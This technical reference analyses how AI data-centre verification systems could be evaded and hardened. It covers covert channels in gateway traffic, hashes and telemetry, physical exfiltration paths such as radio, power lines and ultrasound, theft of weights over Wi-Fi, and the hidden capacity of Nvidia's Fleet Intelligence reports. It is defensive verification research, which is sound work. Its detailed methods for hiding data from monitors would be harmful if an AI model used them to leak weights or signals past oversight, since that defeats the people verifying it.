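When an AI model answers a customer's question, the answer leaves the site as a series of packets. Each packet has a payload containing part of the answer, and headers containing addresses and other information the network needs. The gateway sits just inside the point where the site encrypts its traffic for the internet, so it normally handles readable packets.

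1. Before the packet arrives, a device from each side has taken part in a coin-flip protocol that produces a long list of random numbers. The gateway must use these numbers in order.
2. A component called the warden overwrites the header fields that the sender could have chosen freely, using the next numbers on the list. It sets padding to zero.
3. The warden holds the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule.
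4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payloads of a group of packets. It sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre that carries nothing else.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of the hash. The operator compares it with a hash computed from its own record of the traffic.

One of the fields in step 2 is the source port, a number that helps a computer tell its connections apart. A computer usually picks it from about 28,000 values, so the choice can hide almost 15 bits per connection. Fixed values would close this channel, but some header fields have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack the connection. If one side alone chose the random values, it could hide data in them. If the warden takes the values from a joint list instead, both sides can watch its output through splitters and check that it used the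 right ones.

The warden also has to translate the replies. If it changes port 5000 to 41312 on the way out, it must change 41312 back to 5000 when the reply comes in. For TCP, it must also adjust the sequence number in every packet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

### Checking the hashes

The verifier's hash processor reads the operator's data, so the operator must be sure the processor sends out only correct hashes. Comparing the hashes catches any false one, but a processor designed to leak data could also vary the timing of its messages or the properties of its laser light. The operator therefore runs a second retiming stage on the hash fibre. This stage converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in its colour or polarization, and sends the hashes on at fixed times.

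The operator's retimer might change or drop hashes, so a splitter behind the retimer returns a copy of the retimer's output to the verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

The splitters can detect a false hash but not block it, so the operator should hold each hash until confirming it. The retimer is a good place to do this because it already holds each hash briefly.

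Correct hashes can also reveal data that is easy to guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, so a packet may contain only a standard wrapper and one of about 200,000 possible tokens. Unless the wrapper includes something unpredictable, such as a precise timestamp, the verifier can try every token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could test about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. If each token has 1,000 plausible choices, that is enough to guess almost seven tokens in a row, so they suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together.

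Ten tokens is probably too few. Since language models can compress ordinary text to roughly three bits per token, the same number of guesses would cover about 20 tokens. Hashing 100 packets together is safer and saves storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year if it hashed every packet separately, or two petabytes if it hashed them in groups of 100. The operator would still have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of its own traffic per year for later audits. Cankaya and colleagues expect the hard drives for this to cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site.

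### Active wardens

The term "warden" comes from Simmons' story about two prisoners whose letters pass through a prison warden. An active warden reads and changes the letters. Researchers built a software active warden for internet traffic in the early 2000s, but software was too slow to rewrite every packet on a fast network.

*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) moves most of the work into a programmable network switch. The switch clears optional header fields or sets them to standard values. It also replaces sequence numbers and translates them back, much like the newer gateway. Some fields are harder to standardize because their values vary for legitimate reasons. In the receive window, for example, a computer reports how much data it can currently accept. A warden can't verify that the computer is short of memory, so NetWarden removes the field's last digits.

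In tests, an attacker tried to steal a 2,048-bit key from a server behind the switch:

| Hiding place | Hidden bits without NetWarden | With NetWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Packet identification number | 16 per packet | 0 |
| TCP sequence number | 32 per connection | 0 |
| Partial acknowledgements | 11 per packet | 0 |
| Receive window | 16 per packet | 2 per packet |

The attacker also tried to signal by varying the gaps between packets. When the changes were large, the receiver could read almost every bit without a defence, but did no better than guessing with NetWarden in place.

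NetWarden's switch added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds of delay, handled 99.98 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit port, and could track 200,000 connections at once. Delaying packets normally slows TCP, because the sender waits for acknowledgements. NetWarden sends some acknowledgements before the real receiver does, so the average transfer took only 0.06% longer, compared with 9.8% without these early acknowledgements. But an ordinary server beside the switch does the delaying, and it could handle only 4.5 gigabits per second of suspicious traffic.

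NetWarden wouldn't be enough for an AI treaty. Xing and colleagues assume that everyone trusts the switch, and they leave out data hidden in payloads. NetWarden also retimes only connections that look suspicious in a statistical test. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detection methods are not robust across applications and kinds of signal, and often flag innocent traffic. The 2026 gateway retimes all traffic, so it doesn't depend on detection. It also adds the jointly chosen random numbers, the splitters, and the hashes that let a verifier audit payloads later.

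The newer design may have the same gap as NetWarden, because Cankaya and colleagues don't list the receive window among their remaining channels. A full 100-gigabit link carries about 62 million 200-byte packets per second, so even two bits per packet would add up to 125 megabits per second. A gateway could close this channel by ending each connection itself and opening a new one to the outside with its own window size.

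### Why hashes are easier to clean

Customer traffic is difficult because the gateway has to keep it working. Thousands of customers open and close connections at any time, packets get lost, and both ends need quick replies. The payloads are different every time, and the verifier has no list of correct answers to check them against.

A stream of hashes avoids these problems. Each hash has the same length and only one correct value, which the operator can compute from data it already has. The hashes can go out at fixed times because nobody is waiting for them, and the link needs no free header fields if the two sides agree on a fixed format. The same is true of a daily site report if the operator can recompute every value in it.

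When an attestation report is signed with ordinary ECDSA, the operator can't recompute the signature and the warden can't overwrite it. So even with a gateway, the chip still needs unique signatures or jointly chosen random numbers.

### What still gets through

Cankaya and colleagues expect three kinds of leaks to remain after the warden cleans the headers: timing and order, faked failures, and the AI's answers.

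Retiming packets in batches hides when each one arrived at the gateway, but not how many are in the batch. If a 100-gigabit link releases a batch every 10 milliseconds, a batch can contain up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the number of packets can carry about 19 bits per batch, or roughly 165 million bits a day. This is more than twice the site's budget of 64 million.

The order of the packets can carry far more, because the operator controls every connection and can decide which one sends next. Cankaya and colleagues give no figure for this, but as a rough estimate, choosing among 1,000 connections for each packet would carry about ten bits per packet, or some 600 megabits per second on a full link. Cankaya and colleagues propose that each connection send a fixed number of packets per batch, in an order set by the warden. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections,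 but connections with no data to send would have to send filler.

Faked hardware failures can carry much less data. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If each one interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can encode 13 bits, for a total of about one kilobit a day. A sender could also encode data by choosing which answers to interrupt. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a figure of 17 billion requests a day for a cluster of this size, which would raise the total to about four kilobits a day. That is too little to leak model weights but enough for 15 encryption keys. The verifier can look for unusual failure rates in the traffic that the gateway has already hashed, and the warden could add fake failures to drown out the signal.

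The largest remaining channel is the AI's answers, which could carry about 40 megabits per second if 200,000 GPUs ran at full load.

### Making answers repeatable

The answers can carry this much hidden information only because a checker who replays them has to tolerate small differences. The proposed remedy is to make the answers exactly reproducible, so that any difference is a violation.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A tiny difference can occasionally change which word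 the model outputs.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that chips usually add numbers in the same order on every run. Repeated runs of most models agreed in every bit when the chip type, software and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models that used a routine in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. A different routine fixed this for one of them.

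An operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and it is a single whole number.

The checker doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four Nvidia GPU models round numbers. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real GPU.

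*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of software that turns text into numbers for search, also found that repeated runs gave identical results, but that changing the batch size or hardware changed them. With one compressed format, the results also depended on what else was in the batch. An operator using such a format would have to record whole batches, not just their size.

Another approach is to write software whose results don't depend on batch size. An earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab made models about 20% slower, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 model. But a checker then can't use the results to detect that an operator added undeclared requests to a batch.

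Considerable work remains. Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models, although repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs matched. Training is harder because it more often uses routines that perform operations in an unpredictable order. In a comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader argued that a single unpredictable component breaks exact replay, and that any software update could break it without anyone noticing. The author replied that repeatable results are already normal when models answer questions. The reader conceded this, but not the point about training.

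### How many answers to check

Exact replay can catch a false answer only if someone replays that answer. Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 randomly chosen answers gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of all answers. Counting only raw computing power, this would take about three server processors running all day. It would take at least ten times as many if they also had to reproduce the GPU's rounding.

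Replaying 3,200 answers a day is too few to reliably detect stolen weights. A token can hold at most about 17 bits, so the compressed 70-billion-parameter model would fill about four billion tokens, or 0.012% of what 200,000 busy GPUs produce in a day. If the operator hid the model in that share of its answers, a verifier replaying 3,200 answers would have a 31% chance of checking at least one of them. With 32,000 replays a day, the chance would be 98%. Spreading the theft over several days would not help the operator, because the verifier would replay more answers in that time. The parties should therefore choose the number of replays according to the size of the secret, though a replay can reveal the theft only after the data has left.

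Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible alternative to replay. They let the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, so the verifier's devices would not have to handle it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that they don't depend on trusted hardware, but that the amount of computation they need is a problem. In one demonstration, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs a day would occupy about 30 GPUs, which a large site could spare. But such proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce a GPU's rounding, so they would still leave room for small differences.

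### Objections

Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/2,500 of what a single 100-gigabit link needs. They argue that the separate parts already exist. Stock exchanges use fast programmable chips to copy and timestamp their traffic, and one such chip, which costs about $4,000, could hash 400 gigabits per second with a fraction of its circuits. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration with one AI server in a few months. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the equipment for monitoring a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre.

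This seems a fair answer on cost and speed, but not on security. The most advanced warden so far is NetWarden, which runs on a commercial switch that rival states would have no reason to trust. Simpler equipment is further along in development. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that only limits the bandwidth between groups of chips. Such a limit could allow a site to run models but not train them.

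The gateway also works only on guarded premises, since it can't stop data from leaving by another route. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and treat it as a separate problem. An attacker could also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* replies that the attacker would have to get past every layer of defence each time, and that an attacker who fears detection can't risk a single failure.

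The hardest objection to answer concerns disputes. If the verifier's hash doesn't match the operator's, someone may have tried to send out a secret through the verifier's processor, the operator may have altered its record of the traffic, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit. A site with 100,000 busy GPUs that hashes packets in groups of 100 could produce 170 billion hashes a day. If one in a trillion were wrong by accident, a mismatch would occur about every six days.

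Hashing the operator's record again can't show which of the gateway's two hash processors is wrong, because the record itself is in dispute. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends at least three separate computers for the later audits, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with parts from different suppliers. Similarly, a third hash processor in the gateway would usually show which of the other two was wrong. It wouldn't show whether the error was deliberate, a question the draft leaves open. The draft also lists as unsolved how a device could raise an alarm without the alarm becoming a covert channel.

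That last problem could be larger than it looks. If the retimer blocks every false hash, a dishonest processor can no longer send a whole key in a single hash, but it can still send 37 bits by choosing which of the day's 170 billion hashes to spoil. Larger groups would help here too, because there would be fewer hashes to choose from.

### A processor on every chip

The main alternative is to put the checking device on or next to each AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this device a guarantee processor. It would observe the chip's memory or network traffic, check whether the work follows the rules, and sign a certificate. An enclosure around it would show signs of tampering, or permanently disable the chip if someone broke in.

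A gateway only records traffic for a later audit. A guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run even if the run sent nothing out of the site, and it could stop a forbidden job before it finished. A chip that disables itself is also useful against a government that no longer cares about being caught.

The drawback is that both sides have to trust the processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, using programmable chips whose layout is easier to check, or installing three processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote. The voting setup resembles the gateway's cross-checks, but a site would need 100,000 such setups. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises against relying on any complex chip that two rival states would both have to trust, and argues that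 three decades of work on nuclear inspection equipment produced no such trusted hardware beyond very simple circuits.

The gateway could also be deployed sooner than processors built into new chips, which would take years to reach most of the world's AI computing. Petrie and Aarne describe quicker options, such as replacing the network card beside the chip, but the gateway requires no changes to the chips or their servers.

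For covert channels, gateways and guarantee processors differ most in how many devices report to the outside. If 100,000 guarantee processors each sent a signed certificate to the verifier, each signature could hide 384 bits, and the processors would sit right next to the weights. A gateway system sends hashes from a few places at the edge of the site, and the operator can recompute them. Two rival states that want a system soon would probably do better to start with gateways. If guarantee processors become available later, they could report to a device inside the site, which would check their certificates and pass a single daily summary to the gateway.

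## Signals that bypass the report

A gateway and a strict report format control only what leaves through the reporting link. A site could send one flawless report a day, with room for 15 hidden bits, and still leak its model weights if the hardware can signal another way. In *BitJabber* (2020), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos ran software on ordinary desktop computers that made the radio waves from their memory chips carry data. An antenna close to the computer received up to 300,000 bits per second, and one behind a 15-centimetre concrete wall received 100,000. At the lower rate, the compressed 70-billion-parameter model would leak in about eight days. AI servers use different memory and sit in metal racks, so their rates could be very different, but a better report format wouldn't reduce them.

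### The Shannon–Hartley law

Defenders may never close every such path, but physics limits how fast each one can carry data. For a signal in ordinary random noise, the capacity is

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is in bits per second and B is the width of the frequency band in hertz. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. The bandwidth limits how many separate pulses fit into a second, and the ratio limits how many strengths of pulse the receiver can tell apart. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 30 dB means 1,000 and −30 dB means a thousandth.

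Weakening a strong signal reduces the channel's capacity only slightly at first. In a band 1 gigahertz wide, going from 60 dB above the noise to 50 dB cuts the capacity from 19.9 to 16.6 gigabits per second. Once the signal is well below the noise, the capacity is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so each further 10 dB reduction cuts it to a tenth.

Suppose the parties want to limit that band to 1,000 bits per second. C is then a millionth of B, so the signal-to-noise ratio can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.0000007 (−62 dB). The noise must therefore be at least 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI uses this case in its May 2026 survey of physical channels.

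A defender can lower the channel's capacity by shielding the hardware, which weakens the signal, or by jamming, which adds noise. Sensors also help, because a sender must transmit at lower power to avoid detection. As a rough example, a hidden one-milliwatt transmitter could send about 10 gigabits per second to a receiver ten metres away that has a simple antenna and no noise except its own heat. An enclosure that weakens the signal by 60 dB reduces the capacity to 2 megabits per second, and another 33 dB of shielding or noise reduces it to 1,000 bits per second.

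The power a jammer needs depends heavily on its position. MIRI would put jammers inside the enclosures and assumes in its formula that the shielding weakens only the signal. This holds for a signal between two enclosures, because the receiving enclosure has its own jammer. But if the receiver is outside, the enclosure weakens the noise as much as the signal. In the example, a jammer inside would need about 1.4 kilowatts, while one outside, as far from the receiver as the transmitter is, would need about 1.4 milliwatts.

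### Paths out of a rack

MIRI's survey covers the following paths. The rates come from published experiments, except for the estimates and the last row, which MIRI bases on household power-line modems.

| Path | Rate | What the sender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s nearby, 100 kbit/s through concrete | Software only |
| Optical fibre | Megabits per second (estimate) | Hidden fibre or altered optical parts |
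| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | Purpose-built transducers |
| Vibration in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Transducers on clean, flat metal |
| Ultrasound in coolant | 4 Mbit/s through steel and water | Transducers |
| Electrical signals in coolant | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | A hidden transmitter |
| Power lines | 1 kbit/s | Software only |
| Power lines | At least several Mbit/s | A power-line modem |

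The fastest rates need hardware that does not belong in a server, such as ultrasonic transducers, which turn electrical signals into sound. The coolant experiment also sent its signal across layers of steel and water, not along a pipe. Radio and power lines are more urgent because malicious software can use them without added parts, and MIRI would address them first if time were short.

MIRI admits that calling such a list complete is a strong claim, and asks readers to look for gaps. It deliberately leaves out inherently slow channels, such as heat and magnetism. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal, and one experiment used them to send 40 bits per second out of a shielded cage. At that rate, the compressed model would take 55 years to leak, but an encryption key would take about six seconds. Leaving these channels out is therefore reasonable for weights but not for keys.

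### Shielding and filters

The example design in MIRI's survey puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. One millimetre of steel absorbs almost all of a signal at the frequencies that Zhan and colleagues used, so the openings are harder to shield than the walls. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 dB, but AI racks need openings for large amounts of air, water and power, and for many optical cables. MIRI would route these through channels with at least two right-angle bends and rely on jamming for any remaining leakage.

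Soft mounts under the racks and gaps between them interrupt vibrations, and metal walls block most ultrasound in the air. To stop signals in the coolant, the water would fall through air into a transparent tank, and a connection to the enclosure would ground the water electrically. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody tried to drill up from a tunnel.

Power lines are the most difficult channel to close because the cable has to stay connected. Filters can block high frequencies, but even those made for intelligence agencies usually let through several kilohertz of bandwidth, since stricter ones would waste power. MIRI calculates that 10 kilohertz of bandwidth could carry 67 kilobits per second per cable if the signal were 20 dB above the noise. With 64 cables, a group of eight racks could send 4.3 megabits per second. Adding noise could reduce the rate on each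 cable to tens of bits per second.

A site with 100,000 chips would have roughly 11,000 such cables, and even at 20 bits per second each, they could carry the compressed model out in about four days. The receiver would have to listen to each cable separately, though, and signals mix and fade further along the line. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) received 1,000 bits per second from a computer's own power cable but only 10 at the building's main electrical panel. Guards should therefore watch the rooms where the cables come together as carefully as the racks.

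### Listening through the noise

Sensors can limit how much a sender transmits without being detected. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that when a listener knows the normal level of background noise, the number of bits a sender can transmit undetected grows only with the square root of the time available. A slight excess of power is easier to notice over a longer transmission, so the sender has to use less power the longer it transmits.

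If a sender could hide 1,000 bits in the first hour, for example, it would take 100 hours to hide 10,000. In a year, the sender could hide about 94,000 bits, enough for 366 encryption keys but less than 1/700,000 of the compressed model.

A jammer can undo this protection. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, showed that if the jammer's power varies at random, the listener can't tell a hidden transmission from a fluctuation in the noise. The sender can then transmit at constant power, and the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to time. The jammer doesn't have to cooperate with the sender, so a defender's own jammer could hide the transmission.

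MIRI answers that the defender controls both the jammer and the sensor. The defender can switch the jammer off for a moment too short for the sender to react, or leave it on and subtract the known noise from what the sensor picks up. Engineers have used the second method in ordinary radio equipment to weaken the noise by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000.

Zhan and colleagues warn that their receiver disperses plain random noise, so a jammer should imitate the memory clock's changing frequency. They also say that a monitor tuned to that frequency range could clearly show when their program was sending.

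### Sensors and jammers as spying tools

An antenna that can detect a covert transmission can also pick up secrets that hardware leaks unintentionally. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the radio waves from a consumer Nvidia GPU running a language model. They found that information leaked to an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass, with no malicious software on the GPU. Their attack on a language model's weights at that distance was only a proof of concept and assumed that the attacker knew the model's inputs. Still, a verifier with an antenna a metre from a rack would be well placed to try it.

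The operator should therefore treat the sensors like any other foreign device on the site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the sensors send the verifier only an alarm. Their raw recordings could contain far more information, so these should stay inside the building.

A jammer is a radio transmitter pointed at the racks, so it could carry commands in, possibly even to servers without a radio. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) tested 14 small devices, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, and found that all of them could pick up radio signals through their ordinary circuits, without using any radio parts. With malicious code installed, one board received 1,000 bits per second without errors from 20 metres away.

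Staat and colleagues did not test AI servers, but servers contain many similar small control chips, so removing every antenna does not rule out a link into the server. If the verifier supplies the jammers, the operator should insist on contributing to the random numbers that generate the noise, but without learning the resulting numbers, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

### The price of the defences

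MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. A site with 100,000 chips would pay roughly $6 million to $26 million.

The real cost would be higher because the estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy $40 million of hardware, which is more than the cost of all the defensive parts for the site. For training, MIRI would also convert the signals in hundreds of fast optical links per group from light to electricity and back. It estimates this would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers, which is at least twice the top of the 0.1% to 0.5% range.

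Power filters are the largest uncertainty because manufacturers mostly build them by hand, to order. The survey came from a three-week study, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by the same author, lists the jamming, filters and enclosures as work that engineers still have to do. The cost range is good evidence that the defences are affordable, but nobody has tested a prototype to see whether they work.

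### Weights over Wi-Fi

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, October 2025) uses an experiment to show how a channel of this kind can carry a working AI model. The paper considers a small device that runs an AI model and communicates over Wi-Fi. A dishonest designer or factory alters the device's chip so that every Wi-Fi transmission also carries one byte of the model's weights. The owner's messages arrive as usual, while an eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes.

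The prototype used two programmable radio boards, one as the victim and the other as the eavesdropper. The boards had no room for an AI accelerator, so the team fed in the weights from outside. The experiment therefore tested the radio link but not the hidden connection from an accelerator's memory to the radio. The alteration used about 1% more of the board's logic, and a normal receiver made no more errors than before.

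On a busy connection, the channel carries 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kilobits. The team leaked four models, one of them in two versions:

| Model | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, compressed | 61 kB | 20 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 247 kB | 79 seconds |
| Object detection | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture recognition | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Image classification | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

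With a strong signal, 30 dB above the noise, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and every stolen model was as accurate as the original. At 20 dB, about the minimum for good Wi-Fi, seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, which ruined every model except the compressed digit reader. The eavesdropper could correct the errors by collecting nine copies and taking a majority vote on each bit, which would take almost 18 hours for the largest model.

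Sending nine copies is a very inefficient way to correct so few errors. By Shannon's formulas, a good error-correcting code would need only about 1% more data than a single copy, so a defender shouldn't count on a poor signal to slow a thief down much.

Barbaza and colleagues discuss several defences, but most need something the owner lacks. Tracing the flow of data through the chip requires the design files, and comparing its power use or radio emissions with those of a clean chip requires a clean chip. Cutting the chip open destroys it and could easily miss such a small change. An AI classifier trained on recorded radio signals can recognize this channel, but it may miss types that aren't in its training data.

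### From Wi-Fi to a data centre

At 25 kilobits per second, the compressed 70-billion-parameter model would take about 33 days to leak, so the rate alone would not protect a data centre. But the Wi-Fi device hides the stolen bytes in transmissions its owner expects all day, which a server in a guarded data centre could not do. If a site permits no wireless links, any radio transmission is a violation, and the sensors don't have to decode it or distinguish it from legitimate traffic. A thief would also need to get a hidden transmitter into the server and a receiver within range, despite the enclosure and the guards.

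The threat from altered chips also applies to data centres, because they too have a permitted link, the optical fibre. A chip that drives the fibre's laser could vary the light slightly while sending the right bits, just as the altered Wi-Fi chip changes the signal without changing the message. Comparing hashes or overwriting header fields would not reveal this. Even if an operator has checked every bit on a link, it therefore still needs a step that removes such analogue signals, like the one in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

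## Testing a system, with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as the case

An operator who has to accept a reporting system should test it before switching it on, and again whenever the manufacturer changes it. The operator should start with the easiest tests, which are listing what the system sends, reading its source code, and checking that the installed program matches that code. The operator can then compare the reports with a local copy, measure their timing, and finally have the hardware inspected. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for AI chips, is a good test case because it is already in use and Nvidia has published much of its code.

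### From optional tool to requirement

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service to help data centres find overheating, faulty or idle GPUs. A program called the agent runs on each server and streams measurements to Nvidia's cloud, where the chips' owner can view them.

Nvidia's requirement, announced on 30 November 2026, applies to neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States, and its stated purpose is to combat smuggling. Customers would use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from server telemetry and message travel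 times.

Congress has been considering a legal requirement of this kind. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to report chips they learn have been diverted or tampered with. The bill had not become law when Nvidia made its announcement. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026) reported that Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

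### What the agent sends

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items that describe each server and 55 measurements that the agent collects repeatedly. The descriptive items include network addresses, software versions, and the serial numbers of GPUs and disks. The measurements include temperature, power, memory use, error counts, and the share of time that each type of arithmetic unit is busy.

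Nvidia can learn a lot from these figures even if they contain no hidden data. Memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size. The arithmetic figures show which number formats a job uses, and Nvidia explains that one of these figures helps in tuning compressed models that are answering requests. An operator should decide whether it can accept this open disclosure before looking for covert channels.

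By default, the agent sends measurements every minute, describes the server every hour, and runs an attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. If sending fails, it retries up to three times. The reports use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, and travel over an encrypted web connection. In version 1.2.1 of the code, from April 2026, a report had nine parts, including measurements, events, the agent's settings and attestation data, according to the documentation at pkg.go.dev.

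Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On older chips such as the H100, the agent sends telemetry but no signed evidence.

### How much could hide in a report

The figures in this part are this reference's own upper bounds on how much hidden data the reports could carry. They are not evidence that Nvidia or anyone else has misused that capacity.

Of the 55 measurements, five are fixed values that the operator can look up, such as total memory, and the operator can calculate one more from the others. Another 18 are error counts and slowdown times, which rarely change on a healthy machine. The remaining 31 vary from minute to minute. OpenTelemetry stores each number in 64 bits, with its own timestamp in nanoseconds. The agent reports six of the error counts separately for every NVLink connection between a GPU and its neighbours. Recent GPUs have 18 of these connections,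 so each GPU has about 157 timestamps a minute.

| Part of the report | Free bits per GPU per minute |
|---|---|
| 12 activity ratios, at 64 bits each | 768 |
| 6 counters of traffic and energy, at 40 bits each | 240 |
| 13 other readings, such as temperature and memory use, at 13 bits each | 169 |
| 157 timestamps that the operator can confirm only to the second, at 30 bits each | 4,710 |
| Total | 5,887 |

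A server with eight GPUs could therefore hide about 47,000 bits in each report. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs could hide 850 billion bits a day, which is 13,000 times the budget of 64 million bits. At that rate, the compressed 70-billion-parameter model could be leaked in two hours. But the 100,000 GPUs that use Fleet Intelligence belong to many companies, and no single model is on all of them. For an operator with 1,000 GPUs, the leak would take about eight days.

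The table leaves out text, which has no fixed length. Events can include raw messages from the server's operating system, and the attestation record in pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026) has a field for an error message. Version 1.2 also added a separate identifier to each event. If the agent picks these identifiers at random, as is common, each can hide 122 bits.

The true capacity is probably well below the bound. For example, if recorded reports show that honest timestamps stop at milliseconds, any extra digits would look suspicious, and the total would fall to about 2,700 bits. Limiting each report to one timestamp and rounding the readings would remove most of the remaining capacity.

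A daily attestation with the standard layout can carry at most about 8,800 hidden bits, roughly a thousandth of what a GPU's telemetry can carry in a day. The attestation is also the only part that the GPU signs. The telemetry comes from software on the operator's own server, so a dishonest operator could alter it. Including the telemetry therefore creates a large covert channel while adding very little evidence of which chips a company has.

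Nvidia's settings let an operator turn off measurements and events while keeping the server descriptions and attestation. An operator can also set the agent to export once a day. With the other settings unchanged, each export would then cover only the minute before it, and leaking the model from 1,000 GPUs would take about 33 years. But since version 1.4, the service has used a measurement in each export to tell whether an agent is running, so a server that reports daily might appear offline. Nvidia didn't say in its announcement whether neoclouds may use these settings.

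### Reading the source

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone inspect and change it. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's settings.

A reviewer should start where the data leaves the server and work backwards, listing every network connection, every file the program reads, and every random number it generates. The report's component data needs particular attention because the code declares it as a collection that can contain values of any type. The reviewer therefore has to read each monitoring component to find out what it adds. The review also has to cover gpud, another open-source program that the agent builds on.

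A careful review can show that the agent's code contains no instructions to find model weights and send them out. The claim that the agent is read-only is much less reassuring, because stealing data only requires reading it. The operator can also block the agent from opening files outside a short approved list and let it connect only to Nvidia's reporting addresses.

But the agent is only the last step in handling a GPU reading. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that the reading first passes through the driver, a management library called NVML, and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, the guide for Ubuntu servers, lists a proprietary DCGM package among the agent's requirements. Nvidia's *Install DCGM* describes this package as containing the functionality missing from the open-source version. The GPU's firmware is mostly closed-source too. If malicious firmware hid stolen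 bits in the last digits of an activity ratio, the agent would forward them unchanged, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the agent's code.

### Matching the program to the source

A review of the source code is useful only if the installed program comes from that code. To check this, the operator can compile the same version of the code with the same tools and compare the result with Nvidia's file byte by byte. Nvidia's *Development* gives the commands and the compiler version, Go 1.26.4.

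If the files match, the published code is very likely what runs, unless the compiler is malicious. A mismatch is harder to interpret because compilers often add dates, folder names or other details of the machine they run on. Developers can make a build reproducible by removing these differences. Nvidia's instructions don't mention doing this, so an operator's copy may well differ even if it was built from the same code.

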